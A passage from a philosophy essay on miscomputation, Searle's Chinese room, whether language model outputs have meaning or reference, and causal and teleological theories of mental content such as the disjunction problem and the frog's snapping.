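| Algorithm | Multiply by the factorial of the next number down | Add instead of multiplying |
| Program | The algorithm written in C | A missing bracket or a mistyped variable |
| Physical implementation | A computer with enough memory | A memory chip fails |

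The example shows how hard it can be to assign an error to a level. Negative integers have no factorial. Given −1, the program tries to compute the factorial of −2, then of −3, and so on, moving further from 0, where it would stop. The error could be in the specification, which calls for an answer for every integer, or in the algorithm, which doesn't check for negative numbers. Correcting either would remove the problem, and the program's behaviour doesn't indicate which was the mistake.

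### Why a copy of a program cannot be a bad copy

Floridi and his co-authors ask whether software can malfunction as other artifacts do. They divide malfunctions into two sorts. In a *dysfunction*, an individual object performs less reliably or less well than one can justifiably expect of its type, as when a car's starter motor has lost some teeth and sometimes fails to start the car. In a *misfunction*, an object has an unwanted and avoidable side effect, though it may otherwise do its job, as when a camera takes good pictures but burns the photographer's hand.

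Under both definitions, whether a thing is faulty depends on how similar things perform. A cheap dart gun that often misses is not dysfunctional if cheap dart guns generally miss that often. Floridi and colleagues think that a petrol car that pollutes is not misfunctioning as long as there is no comparable alternative. They think an oven that scorches the kitchen floor is misfunctioning, because other ovens don't do this. If the maker left the heat shield out of every oven of that model, the fault lies in the model, and the maker has to recall them all.

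They conclude that an individual copy of a program can neither dysfunction nor misfunction. A program considered as a type can't dysfunction either, and it can misfunction only under narrow conditions. When a program doesn't do what people wanted, the cause is always a mistake in its design, and the program may be correctly carrying out a design that nobody intended. They therefore reject Ruth Millikan's claim that anything with a function must be capable of being defective.

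The contrast with screwdrivers makes the claim about copies plausible. A bent screwdriver made from a good design is still a screwdriver of that design. But if copying changes a character in a program, one can say that the result is a perfect copy of a different program. This depends on treating programs as texts. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Philosophy of Computer Science*, James Moor argued in 1978 that the division between software and hardware is a practical one, not a division between two kinds of entity, since one can examine the same program as encoded instructions or as a physical state of the machine. If a stray electrical charge flips a digit in the memory that holds the vault's program, the stored copy has physically deteriorated. Floridi and his colleagues can call that a hardware fault, but then software is free of malfunctions partly because of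 how they choose to describe it.

### Dewhurst's argument that there is no miscomputation

Suppose the gate in the vault gives a high output when the combined voltage from the two keys exceeds a threshold. A turned key supplies 5 volts and an unturned key supplies none. The threshold was originally 7.5 volts, but it has fallen to 2.5 with age.

| Keys turned | Total voltage | Output when new | Output after the drift |
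|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | low | low |
| One | 5 | low | **high** |
| Both | 10 | high | high |

If high counts as 1, an AND gate has become an OR gate. Nobody has relabelled anything, and the door now opens for one key. This looks like as clear a case of miscomputation as one could ask for, but Joe Dewhurst denies that it is one. His argument runs as follows:

1. To compute is to transform digits according to a rule, and the rule is the one embodied in the machine's physical structure.
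2. A machine would miscompute only if it computed but departed from that rule.
3. When a designer, manufacturer, programmer or user makes a mistake, the machine still follows the rule embodied in its structure. The mistake belongs to the person.
4. When a fault stops the machine from computing, it doesn't compute wrongly, because it doesn't compute.
5. When a fault changes the machine's structure and it goes on computing, the rule changes too, and the machine follows the new rule.
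6. Therefore no machine miscomputes.

The third premise covers every row of the vault table except the one about the drifted gate. Dewhurst defended this premise in 2014, when he still thought that physical faults could cause miscomputation. He added the fifth premise in 2020. He agrees that the drifted gate is a malfunctioning component, but he says it does nothing wrong as a computing device, since it responds to its inputs exactly as its new structure requires.

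One obvious objection is that the gate no longer computes what its makers designed it to compute, so we may as well say that it miscomputes. Dewhurst thinks this is fairly harmless in casual speech but encourages a misunderstanding, because the gate's behavior depends on its own structure and never on the designer's rule. He also denies that he is telling engineers how to talk. The various problems they call miscomputations need different remedies, and a programmer who has to correct a line of code learns little from a word that also covers worn-out parts.

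Dewhurst makes one concession to semantic theories of computing, which hold that a machine computes only if its states represent something. On such a theory, a fault could make a state misrepresent the machine's surroundings and so lead to a wrong output, which might count as miscomputation. Anyone sure that miscomputation exists therefore has a reason to prefer a semantic theory. Dewhurst rejects semantic theories, so he drops Piccinini's requirement instead.

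Dewhurst also applies the argument to computer viruses. An infected computer either continues to compute, though not as its owner would like, or stops computing. The virus causes a malfunction relative to the owner's purposes, but it works as its writer intended. He extends the argument to brains with an example from Justin Garson, in which a child who became aggressive to cope with an abusive home may be diagnosed with conduct disorder after moving to a safe one. Dewhurst compares this to a design error, because the brain works as it developed to work but is now in the wrong environment. Alzheimer's disease is more like the drifted gate, since it physically changes how the brain computes.

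The argument is stronger for lasting changes like the drift than for momentary ones. Suppose the gate is in good condition, but a surge of current makes its output high once when only one key has been turned. Dewhurst could say that the gate's structure changed for that instant, and its rule with it. But if the rule changes with every deviation, it is trivial that machines follow their rules, just as it was trivial that Putnam's rock ran its program. He could also say that the gate briefly stopped computing, but the door still opened in response to the high output. The most natural description is that the gate has a stable structure, which embodies AND, and that its output departed from AND on this occasion. That would be a miscomputation by his own second premise.

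### Tucker's two questions

Tucker (2018), in *How to Explain Miscomputation*, agrees with Dewhurst that a machine's own structure determines what it computes, but he thinks machines do miscompute. He compares miscomputing with misbehaving. A child who throws his broccoli across the room when he should be eating it is still behaving, and we can say both what he is doing and what he should be doing. In the same way, "to miscompute is to compute". Piccinini had counted a machine with a dead battery as miscomputing, but Tucker excludes this case because the machine is not computing. A theory of miscomputation must then explain what a faulty machine computes, what it should compute, and how the two can differ.

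Tucker looks inside the machine to find out what it computes, on the grounds that a computational description should explain the machine's behaviour. We explain why salt dissolves by saying that it is soluble, which is a fact about how salt responds to water. Likewise, saying that a gate computes OR describes in abstract terms how its outputs depend on its inputs, including inputs it never receives. The gate's history, its surroundings and its makers' intentions don't belong in this description.

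Something other than the machine's structure must determine what it *should* compute, because that structure is the same whether or not anyone wanted it that way. Tucker mentions designers' intentions, a history of selection, and the machine's role in a larger system as possible sources of this standard. He doesn't choose among theories of function, because he needs only for the standard to lie at least partly outside the machine, and all the usual theories place it there. If two people intended the machine to compute different functions, it may miscompute relative to one intention and not the other.

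Tucker thinks Piccinini has trouble saying what a broken machine computes, because Piccinini relies on the machine's purpose. Piccinini suggested to him that the purpose might determine which voltages count as which digits, even in a machine that no longer works. Suppose that a gate is supposed to treat anything up to 3 volts as 0 and anything above 5 volts as 1, and that it should output 0 when both inputs are 1. Damage has made it respond the same way to all voltages up to 6. It receives 6 volts on both inputs and outputs 3 volts. If the gate's purpose determines the digits, it has received two 1s and correctly returned 0. But this implies that the gate responds differently to 6 volts and 3 volts, and its fault is that it doesn't. Tucker would say that the gate received two 0s and returned 0. His description seems right, and a technician who relied on the other one would look for the fault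 in the wrong place.

On Tucker's theory, purposes have no part in determining whether something computes, so solar systems probably compute something. He accepts this, but offers an alternative to people who don't. The alternative is that a thing computes only if computing is one of its purposes, but its structure alone determines which function it computes.

The two ways of labelling the voltages cause a further problem. Marcin Miłkowski objected to *Miscomputing Individualistically*, an earlier draft of Tucker's paper, that one may have to look at the rest of the circuit to decide whether a gate computes AND or OR. In the published paper, Tucker accepts that structure doesn't decide between the two and treats this as an advantage. But it makes the drifted gate harder to describe. When new, the gate gave a high output only if both inputs were high. Now it gives a low output only if both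 inputs are low. Without labels, this is the same pattern with high and low exchanged, so one might wonder whether the gate's computation has changed at all. Tucker can answer that it has if he distinguishes the higher voltages from the lower ones. His example of a standard does this, since it requires a component to output more than 5 volts when it receives more than 5 volts. The exchange also matters to the bank, because the door opens when the output is high.

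### Four descriptions of the drifted gate

| Account | Description of the gate | Does it miscompute? |
|---|---|---|
| Piccinini | Its function is to compute AND, and it gives the wrong output for one key | Yes |
| Fresco and Primiero | It has an operational malfunction, at the level of physical implementation | Yes |
| Dewhurst | It is a malfunctioning component that correctly computes OR | No |
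| Tucker | It computes OR when it should compute AND | Yes |

They would all accept that the threshold has fallen, that the door now opens with one key, and that the gate was supposed to require both keys. A technician could replace the gate without knowing which of them is right.

Dewhurst and Tucker differ mainly about words. Dewhurst is willing to say that a mismatch between what a machine does and what it is supposed to do explains what people usually call miscomputation. He only wants to keep the word "computation" for what the machine actually does, and suspects that Tucker might agree. Tucker wrote in his draft that labels matter "only so much", as long as a theory explains how a machine can compute one function when it should compute another. They still disagree about whether "it should compute AND" is a standard for the gate's computing or only for the gate as a component. Little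 seems to depend on the answer, but Tucker's way of talking seems more natural because the standard is stated in computational terms.

The disagreement between Tucker and Piccinini is more than verbal. Piccinini holds that computing requires a function, so a calculator that came together by chance would not compute until somebody gave it one. Tucker holds that it would compute from the start but could not *mis*compute until something supplied a standard. Both would expect the same numbers on the display, but they disagree about whether there could be computation in a world where nothing had a purpose. They also disagree about how to describe the gate that no longer distinguishes 3 volts from 6. Tucker's view of the gate is better, because the question is how the gate responds to voltages.

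### When software does exactly what its programmer wrote

Now suppose the gate is sound, but the programmer has mistyped the hours for one-key mode. The processor carries out every instruction correctly, and the vault opens for one key at midnight. Piccinini calls this a miscomputation due to incorrect programming. Dewhurst says the machine made no mistake, and Floridi and his colleagues would say the program didn't malfunction, but none of them would excuse the programmer by blaming the computer.

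Dewhurst often says, correctly, that one cannot blame the machine, but blame and correctness are separate matters. If a mathematician publishes a proof with a false step, we blame her, not the proof, but the proof is still wrong. In the same way, the vault's program can be wrong by the bank's standard although only a person can be at fault for it. That person need not be the programmer. The designer may have given her the wrong hours, or an employee may have pressed the wrong button. People twice asked Charles Babbage, the nineteenth-century designer of calculating engines, whether his machine would give the right answers if somebody put in the wrong figures. Dewhurst quotes his reply that he could not understand what confusion of ideas would lead anyone to ask.

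The diagnosis also determines how many locks need fixing. If one gate has drifted, the bank has to replace only that gate. If the program has the wrong hours, every lock that runs it will open at midnight, and the maker has to correct them all, as with the ovens that had no heat shield.

These judgements assume that somebody has laid down what the software should do. Petricek, in *Miscomputation in Software Development*, points out that calling a program faulty depends on a specification other than its code, and that large software systems rarely have a complete one. Nobody wrote the detailed rules for a trained neural network either. If the bank's contract requires only that the vault be secure, and nobody discussed one-key mode, the maker can say that the lock works as designed. The bank can reply that no one would expect a secure vault to open at night for a single key. Both the gate and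 the program did what they were made to do, so a court would have to consider what the bank could reasonably expect.

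## Whether a program's symbols mean anything to the machine

When the vault opened at midnight, the bank could call its program wrong without asking whether the lock's opening meant anything. But a sentence on a screen can be false only if it means something. Everyone agrees that the sentences computers print mean something to people. Searle (1980) argued in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* that running a program, however good, is not enough to make them mean anything to the computer.

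Searle had in mind a program by Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale that answered questions about stories. In one story, a man's hamburger arrives burned to a crisp and he storms out of the restaurant without paying. The program could answer that the man didn't eat the hamburger, although this isn't in the story. Searle gave the name "strong AI" to the claim that a computer running such a program literally understands the story. He didn't object to "weak AI", which uses programs only as tools for studying the mind.

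### The man in the room

Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagines being locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing and a set of rules in English. The rules tell him which symbols to hand back in response to which others, and he recognises the symbols only by their shapes. He doesn't know that the people outside call the batches "a script", "a story" and "questions", and call what he hands back "answers". Eventually his answers are as good as a native speaker's. He also answers questions about stories in English, and to the people outside, his answers in both languages look equally good. But he understands the English stories and not a word of the Chinese ones.

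Searle later set out the argument in steps, which SIUE's *Searle*, a set of teaching notes, gives roughly as follows:

1. Programs are formal. They specify what to do with symbols according to their shapes.
2. Minds have contents. A thought about a hamburger is about a hamburger.
3. Form does not suffice for content.
4. Therefore running a program does not suffice for having a mind, or for understanding anything.

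Few people deny that programs are formal or that minds have contents, so the argument depends mostly on the claim that form is not enough for content. The Chinese room is meant to support that claim. The man inside has the whole program and follows it perfectly, but the symbols mean nothing to him.

The teaching notes also give a quicker reason for the claim: one formal system can have endlessly many interpretations. In the 8-bit adder, for example, one pattern of voltages can stand for 44 or for 211. But this shows only that a pattern alone doesn't determine its meaning. A running program is also a physical process in a particular machine, which may have cameras, users and a history. Searle answers that these belong to the machine and not to the program, since the same program could run without them.

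That seems right, but it makes Searle's conclusion narrower than people often suppose. He says that machines can think, because brains are machines that do, and he allows that Martians might think with brains made of different stuff. If the argument works, it rules out only that a computer understands merely because of its program. Searle also believes that actual computers understand nothing at all, whereas he at least partly understands German. To support this stronger claim, he has to add that computers lack the causal powers by which brains produce understanding, and he does not say what those powers are.

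### Replies from Berkeley, Yale and MIT

Searle presented the example to several people who worked in artificial intelligence. Those at Berkeley replied that the man is only part of a system that also includes the rule book, the scratch paper and the stores of symbols, and that the whole system understands Chinese even though he doesn't. Searle answers that the man could memorise everything and work outdoors. He would then contain the entire system and still not understand Chinese, so the system can't understand it either, because "there isn't anything in the system that isn't in him".

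This doesn't follow. A laptop can run a program that imitates an old pocket calculator. The imitated calculator is limited to eight digits and the laptop isn't, even though everything in the imitated calculator is also in the laptop. So a system inside the man might have a property that he lacks. Searle is on firmer ground when he says that nobody has given an independent reason to believe that the system understands. The only evidence is that it has the right program and gives the right answers, and the two sides disagree about whether that is enough. He adds that by the same reasoning his stomach would understand things, since one can describe it as processing information. But stomachs don't answer questions, and on a strict account of implementation such as Chalmers's, they don't run Schank's program. I think neither side wins this exchange, which means that Searle hasn't established the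 counterexample he claimed to have.

<br>

At Yale, people suggested putting the computer inside a robot that could see, walk and hammer nails. Searle points out that this already concedes that handling symbols is not enough by itself, since it adds causal relations with the world. He then puts himself inside the robot. Some of the Chinese symbols now come from a television camera, and some of those he hands back move the robot's legs, but he knows nothing about this and understands no more than before. The concession is all he needs against strong AI. His second point is weaker, because it again takes the man's ignorance as evidence about the whole robot. If a symbol regularly appears when there is a hamburger in front of the camera, it might be about hamburgers whether or not the man knows it. (Causal and selectional theories of content try to say when that would be so.)

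Others proposed a program that simulates every neuron in the brain of a Chinese speaker as she reads the stories. Searle replaces the neurons with water pipes and has the man open and close valves according to a rule book until the Chinese answers come out. He says that neither the man nor the pipes understand Chinese. He compares the simulation to a simulated rainstorm, which doesn't make anyone wet, because it copies the pattern of the brain's activity but not its power to produce understanding.

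But some simulations do reproduce the thing they simulate. The calculator simulated on the laptop gives people their sums, and Searle himself says his desk adding machine can calculate although it has no intentionality. So the rainstorm example supports his argument only if understanding is more like rain than like calculating. The water pipes example doesn't settle this, since it is also hard to see how a mass of neurons could understand Chinese. Searle's answer shows that a perfect simulation might not understand anything, but it gives us little reason to think it wouldn't.

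Finally, some people asked how Searle knew that anyone else understood Chinese, if not from their behaviour. He replied that the problem is what he is attributing to other people when he says that they have thoughts, not how he knows that they have them. This is his best answer, because behaviour can be good evidence of understanding without being the same thing, just as spots can be good evidence of measles without being the disease.

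Searle is less convincing about when to disregard the evidence. He agrees that we would attribute thoughts to a robot that behaved just like a person, but says we would stop once we learned that a formal program explained its behaviour. But someone might one day explain people's behaviour entirely in terms of neurons, and nobody would conclude that people don't think. Searle needs a reason why an explanation in terms of programs rules out understanding when one in terms of neurons does not.

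### Original and derived meaning

Searle holds that any intentionality we seem to find in computers exists only in the minds of their programmers and users. People say that an adding machine knows how to add but not how to divide, or that a chess computer wants to take the bishop. He thinks this way of talking is natural, because tools extend people's purposes, but only metaphorical. In his view, the intentionality of a computer's symbols is derived from the original intentionality of thoughts.

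One argument for original intentionality is that not all meaning can be borrowed. If the marks on a map are about a town only because cartographers interpret them that way, and the cartographers' thoughts are about the town only because somebody else interprets them, the meaning would have no source. Searle also argues that psychology has to distinguish things with minds from things without. If having a mind depended on the observer, anyone could decide that people have no minds and that hurricanes do. The computer scientist John McCarthy had written that even thermostats can be said to have beliefs. Searle thinks that any theory implying this is thereby refuted, though he says he is asserting this, not arguing for it.

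The regress shows that if there is any meaning at all, not all of it can be borrowed in this way. It doesn't show that brains have original meaning and computers don't. Kripke's sceptic doubted that any fact about a person makes it true that she means addition by "plus", so we can't assume that people are the source. Dennett goes further and holds that even people lack original intentionality.

The word "derived" also covers two different relations. A child gets nearly all her words from other people, and she might never have thought about electrons if nobody had taught her the word. But her thoughts would still be about electrons if her teachers stopped interpreting her. The marks on a map are derived in a stronger sense, because they would mean nothing if nobody had ever taken them to stand for anything. Searle needs the stronger claim that a language model's internal states depend on interpretation,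 as the marks on a map do. That claim doesn't follow from the fact that the model's words come from people, as the child's do.

Suppose he is right, and a computer prints "5" when somebody types "2 plus 2 equals?". The computer doesn't know that "5" means 5. Its answer is wrong because the people who built and use it take the digits to stand for numbers. The printout is therefore false for its readers, although no individual reader decides what it means, and one who took "5" for a date would have misread it. But the computer has asserted nothing, so it isn't mistaken in the way a person is when she adds 2 and 2 in her head and gets 5.

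A misprinted timetable also gives a false departure time without believing it, but the railway company has made a claim, and passengers can complain to it. When a chatbot produces a false sentence, its developer may never have seen the sentence or considered whether it was true. On Searle's view, the screen can then show a false statement that nobody has made.

### An argument that the outputs mean nothing

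Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, deny even that the sentence is literally false. They argue as follows:

1. The words that someone or something produces have literal meaning only if the producer has certain intentions and other attitudes.
2. Language models do not have attitudes of the right kind.
3. Therefore what language models produce has no literal meaning.

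Their main example is a woman called Sita, who says "A bat is stuck in the window". She thinks she sees the animal, but everyone else can tell that it is a cricket bat, so they take her to be talking about that. Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to agree that what she said is false. If so, "bat" meant the animal because that is what she meant by it, even though the other reading was more natural and would have made her sentence true.

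This would show only that intentions settle ambiguities, so they give a more general argument. Any string of sounds or marks could have had endlessly many meanings. Conventions select among these, but the speaker's intentions determine which conventions apply. "There is something in the boot" is about a car in British English and footwear in Canadian English. But speakers can't choose just any meaning. If Sita is in Toronto and has no reason to expect anyone to understand her, she can't use "boot" to mean the back of a car. The intentions needn't be conscious. A child who has never thought about conventions can have such intentions, because her concept of a bat explains why she says "bat".

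Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that language models lack such intentions because of how they work. Before a model processes a text, software breaks the text into short strings of characters called tokens and gives each a number. The strings are chosen for efficiency and often don't correspond to words or other units of meaning. The token for "bat" is the same whether the writer meant the animal or the cricket bat. The same kind of network can also learn from images, proteins or brain scans, and nothing in the numbers indicates that they stand for language. Training rewards the model for predicting tokens, so if it intends anything, they say, it intends to predict tokens.

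Some of this argument is weaker than it looks. A model does start with the same list of numbers for every "bat", but later stages of processing change the list based on the surrounding words, so "bat" gets different numbers in a passage about caves than in one about cricket. Their deeper objection is that one could interpret any such numbers in many ways. That is also true of the activity of Sita's neurons, yet they credit her with one concept for the animal and another for the cricket bat. It is not clear why her brain can have such concepts if a network can't.

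Hattiangadi and Schoubye make a similar objection to the suggestion that words get their meanings from their relations to other words. The suggestion is most plausible for "and". A model might count as meaning *and* by the word if it reliably goes from two sentences to their conjunction and back. They reply that an AND gate has the same pattern, even though its 1s and 0s can stand for bright and dim lights, so the pattern amounts to the word "and" only if what it joins already has meaning. This is a good reply, at least for "and", and it is close to Searle's claim that form does not suffice for content.

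People do learn things from chatbots, so Hattiangadi and Schoubye have to explain how meaningless strings can be informative. They argue that readers give the strings "ersatz" meaning by pretending that a competent speaker of English produced them. Suppose somebody asks whether any mammals can fly, and the chatbot replies that a bat is a mammal and can fly. On their view, there is no fact about whether "bat" in the reply means the animal or a cricket bat. The reader should still choose the animal, because that reading is relevant and more likely to teach her something. Choosing the cricket bat would be unhelpful, but it wouldn't be a misunderstanding, because the reply has no meaning of its own. They conclude that chatbot outputs aren't testimony, and leave open how people come to know things from those outputs.

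This account makes it awkward to say that a machine has made an error. Suppose a model receives a photograph of a cricket bat in a window and produces Sita's sentence. Sita said something false, but the model's sentence is true on one reading and false on the other, and on this account neither reading is correct. If readers always choose the interpretation from which they can learn most, they will tend to choose the one on which the sentence is true. Hattiangadi and Schoubye describe "hallucinations" as sentences that are false on their most natural interpretation, which is probably what most people mean by the word. But an engineer who counts a model's false answers is then counting how often a pretence results in a falsehood.

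### Words with a history

Other philosophers think that a word can refer to something because of how a community has used it, whatever is going on in the speaker. This is a form of externalism, the view that meaning depends partly on things outside the speaker's mind. It owes much to Kripke's *Naming and Necessity*, a different work from the one about plus and quus. As *Making AI Intelligible* (2024) explains, Kripke thought that a name passes from person to person along a chain that leads back to its bearer. Someone at the far end can use the name to talk about the bearer while knowing almost nothing about him.

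Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, apply this to machines. Suppose ants crawling in the sand happen to trace out the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". Meanwhile your friend Luke, who had never heard of Peano before reading this sentence, texts it to you. Luke has said something false, because it was Gödel who proved this, while the ants have said nothing. Luke has never met Peano, and his only substantial belief about him is wrong, but unlike the ants he belongs to a community whose use of the name goes back to Peano.

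The same goes for ordinary nouns. Many people can't tell an elm from a beech, but if one of them points at an elm and calls it a beech, she has said something false about the tree. Her word refers to beeches because that is how her community, including its experts, uses it. So if a language model learns from the sentence Luke read and then produces that sentence, its word can still refer to Peano, even though the model has never had any contact with him.

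This undermines a common argument that models produce only meaningless strings. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) reports that Emily Bender and Alexander Koller define meaning as a relation between form and something outside language, especially what a speaker intends to communicate. *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?* (Koch, 2025) describes their best-known example, a very intelligent octopus that eavesdrops on people and learns to imitate how they use the word "coconut". Bender and Koller say the octopus doesn't know what the word means, because it has never been on land and can't connect the word to the world. An externalist can agree that the octopus wouldn't recognise a coconut, but point out that Luke wouldn't recognise Peano either.

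The most serious objection comes from Kripke himself, who thought that someone who picks up a name has to intend to use it with the same reference as the person he heard it from. If he hears "Napoleon" and gives the name to his pet aardvark, his word no longer refers to the emperor. Hattiangadi and Schoubye rely on this condition and argue that language models can't meet it. Mandelkern and Linzen accept that some such intention may be necessary, but think it would have to be very undemanding, since children refer to things without reflecting on it. They leave open whether a language model can have even this minimal intention, and whether it belongs to a speech community.

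Koch assumes that models have no intentions and argues that they can refer to things without them. Kripke's condition is meant to ensure that a new user of a name continues the old use. People can name an aardvark "Napoleon", so whether they continue the old use depends on their intentions. Engineers build language models to use words as the training texts use them, and Koch thinks this design ensures the same continuity. Mitchell Green objects that models don't use words in "just the same way" as people, since they can't look at a beach ball and call it red. In *What does it take to establish reference in LLMs?*, Koch fairly replies that he never claimed they could, and that people can refer to things they have never seen.

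Names that many people share are harder for him. There are millions of men called Muhammad, and Hattiangadi and Schoubye ask which of them a model's word refers to. Their question is an objection to Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever, who propose that a word refers to the main causal source of the information the system received with it in training. If that source is the famous boxer, a model that tells another Muhammad his credit score has actually made a claim about the boxer's score. Green, in *Large Language Models and the Varieties of Meaning*, doesn't see such cases as a problem. He thinks that context often shows which person a name refers to, and that sometimes there is no answer, as also happens when people use names. Context does seem to be enough for the customer who asked about his own credit score, but then the conversation determines which Muhammad the name refers to, and the name's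 history only supplies the candidates.

### False sentences that nobody asserts

Green also argues that a machine's words can have meaning without a speaker's intention to communicate. He can utter the Swahili sentence "Mbwa anabweka" with some grasp of its grammar but no idea what it means. The sentence still means that the dog barks, and it is still true or false. J. L. Austin called such an utterance a phatic act, and distinguished it from an illocutionary act, such as asserting that the dog barks, in which the speaker commits himself to what he says. An actor understands his lines but doesn't assert them. Green thinks that language models handle grammar well enough to perform phatic acts, and takes no position on whether they can assert anything.

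Koch objects that phatic acts need intentions as well. Somebody whose cough happens to sound like "go" hasn't uttered the English word. This is true, but a language model doesn't produce English words by accident. If its design can replace the intention to continue using a name, as Koch believes, it is hard to see why the design can't also replace the intention to speak English.

Relying on design, however, brings the argument back to Searle. The designers' intentions now take the place of the speaker's, and meaning that a thing has because of its designers looks like derived meaning. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* takes a similar view. It denies that a model's names belong to human chains of communication, but allows the model's outputs a derivative kind of reference, with meaning and truth-value. Searle could accept most of what the externalists say about words, since he never denied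 that a printout can be false in English, so their main disagreement is with Hattiangadi and Schoubye.

That dispute depends partly on whether a sentence can keep its public meaning when nobody means anything by it. Hattiangadi and Schoubye agree that a photocopy of Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* is meaningful, because the copier preserves what she wrote. They deny that a language model does anything similar, because it would have learned the same settings and produced the same strings if English words had meant different things but followed one another in the same patterns. But the photocopier would also have produced the same marks, and the copy would have had a different meaning. So a machine can pass on meaning without being sensitive to it. The better objection is that a model composes sentences that no author wrote or meant. Here the externalists still seem to me to have the stronger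 case, because the model's words and grammar are those of a public language, and a reader who takes "Peano" to refer to Gödel is mistaken.

Mandelkern and Linzen end with a man called Izzy, who has spent his whole life in a sensory deprivation chamber with only a screen of text that responds to his brainwaves. He learns to use it and sends messages such as "Get me out of here!" and "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". Most people would say that he is talking about Peano, although he has had no other contact with the world. The example is persuasive about reference, but Izzy has a human brain, and we naturally assume that he believes what he writes. If he does, he is mistaken about Peano. A language model that produces the same sentence has produced a false sentence about Peano, but it is mistaken only if it has some state that amounts to believing the sentence.

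## How a state can be about something and get it wrong

A belief about Peano represents him and can be false. A map gets these features from the people who interpret it. Not every belief can get them that way, so many philosophers have looked for the source of a state's content (what it represents) in causes or history. The hardest part has been explaining how such a state could be wrong.

A woman who glimpses crumpled paper blowing down the street may see it as a cat. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes her brain state, its content (*cat*) and its target (the paper). She is wrong because the paper isn't a cat. If the content expanded to include every target, she would never be wrong, but her state would no longer be about cats in particular. So a theory that makes error impossible doesn't explain content.

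### A cow on a dark night

On the simplest causal theory, a mental state represents whatever causes it. Horses cause a certain state in the woman's brain, which we can call HORSE. One dark night a cow causes it too. We want to say that she mistook the cow for a horse. But the cow is now among the causes of HORSE, so on this theory HORSE means *horse or cow on a dark night*, and she did see one of those. Any apparent mistake adds its cause to the state's meaning, so it doesn't count as a mistake. For a similar reason, Putnam's rock couldn't run its program incorrectly.

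Jerry Fodor made this famous in 1984 as the disjunction problem, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content*. It also arises when nobody makes a mistake. A question about last year's Derby can make the woman think of horses, but HORSE doesn't mean *horse or question about the Derby*. Whenever she sees a horse, the light it reflects and the image on her retina also help cause HORSE, though she isn't thinking about either.

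One might say that a state is about only what causes it in good conditions. At noon and from a few yards away, only horses produce HORSE, so HORSE means *horse*. Fodor objected that we could equally well take it to mean *horse in good light*. And even if HORSE means *horse* at noon, we still have to explain why it means that at midnight, because otherwise the woman isn't wrong about the cow.

### Dretske's indicators

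Fred Dretske started from the sense in which smoke means fire. He said that one event indicates another if, given the background conditions, the first never happens without the second. A ringing doorbell indicates that someone is at the door, but it would stop doing so if people made doorbells out of nuts and squirrels began to ring them. Indication can't be false, since a bell that rings for a squirrel doesn't indicate a visitor.

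Dretske therefore proposed that a state represents what it has the *function* of indicating. A fuel gauge is supposed to indicate how much fuel there is, so it can misrepresent the level if it sticks. In animals, he thought, a state gets such a function when evolution or learning recruits it to control movement because of what it indicates. If the state later occurs when what it is supposed to indicate is absent, the animal has made a mistake.

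Dretske tested the idea on ocean bacteria that contain tiny magnets. The magnets pull them towards magnetic north, and so down into sediment with relatively little oxygen, where they thrive. Someone who holds a bar magnet nearby can lead them up to their deaths. Whether this is "nature's way of making a mistake", which Dretske was hoping to find, depends on the magnets' function. Their indication is wrong if their function is to indicate where there is little oxygen, but correct if it is to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field. Selection favoured magnets that did both, because the bacteria found the sediment by following the field.

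Dretske agreed that this wasn't a clear case of error, and for a time he also required learning, because an animal that can always learn new ways to detect the same thing has no fixed list of nearby signs that its state could be about instead. Barry Loewer pointed out that the list is complete once the animal dies and can learn no more. Dretske later dropped the requirement, except for the kind of content that explains behaviour.

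### Fodor's asymmetric dependence

Fodor tried to do without functions. If horses didn't cause HORSE in the woman, cows wouldn't cause it on dark nights either. But if a street lamp stopped her from mistaking cows for horses, horses would still cause HORSE. The mistaken uses depend on the correct ones, but not the reverse. So Fodor could say that HORSE means *horse* without mentioning her history or anyone's purposes.

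Mark Bickhard's *Interaction and Representation* uses an example from biology to show that asymmetric dependence isn't enough to make something a representation. A signalling molecule docks on a cell and sets off activity inside it. A poison that mimics the molecule has the same effect, and can do so only because the real molecule can. The dependence is asymmetric, but the cell hasn't mistaken one molecule for the other, because it doesn't represent molecules. Fodor could reply that he is explaining what mental symbols mean, not which things are mental symbols.

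His theory may also rely on functions, though it appears not to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the theory refers to an "intact" perceiver, which presumably means one whose eyes and brain work properly.

### What the frog gets wrong

A frog will flick its tongue at anything small and dark that moves past its eyes. In a pond this usually gets it a fly. If somebody rolls a lead pellet past the frog and it snaps, whether it has made a mistake depends on what its visual state represents:

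| What the frog snaps at | If the state means *fly* | If it means *frog food* | If it means *small dark moving thing* |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fly | right | right | right |
| A small dark pellet of food | wrong | right | right |
| A lead pellet | wrong | wrong | right |
| An experimenter's hand | wrong | wrong | wrong |

Dretske's original proposal doesn't settle which column is correct. As long as everything small, dark and moving in the pond is a fly, the state indicates all three, and it is hard to say which of them it was recruited to indicate. Fodor's test seems to favour the last column. Flies affect the frog only by being small, dark and moving, so if small, dark, moving things didn't affect it, flies wouldn't either. But if every fly turned white, the frog would still snap at lead pellets.

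Ruth Millikan determines a state's content by looking at what uses the state. When a beaver slaps the water with its tail, nearby beavers dive. Diving has helped beavers survive because the splash has coincided with danger often enough, so the splash means *danger*, even if many splashes are false alarms. The frog's visual state guides its prey-catching system. That system helped ancestral frogs only when there was food where they snapped, so on her theory the state means *frog food*, and the frog is wrong about the lead pellet.

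Karen Neander looks instead at what produces the state. Evolution can select an eye only for responding to things it can detect, and a frog's eye can't detect nutrients. It can detect a small dark moving thing, so on her view the state represents that, and the frog is right about the lead pellet. Her view still allows for error, because frogs with certain brain damage try to catch an experimenter's hand or even their own legs.

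Fodor objected that if flies and small dark moving things always occur together, natural selection can't favour detecting one rather than the other. The usual reply is that selection depends on which property causes the benefit, so hearts were selected for pumping blood and not for the thumping that accompanies it. But this doesn't settle what the frog's state is about, because frogs got food by detecting small dark moving things, and both the detecting and the feeding helped them survive. Millikan and Neander agree about this history but base the state's content on different parts of it.

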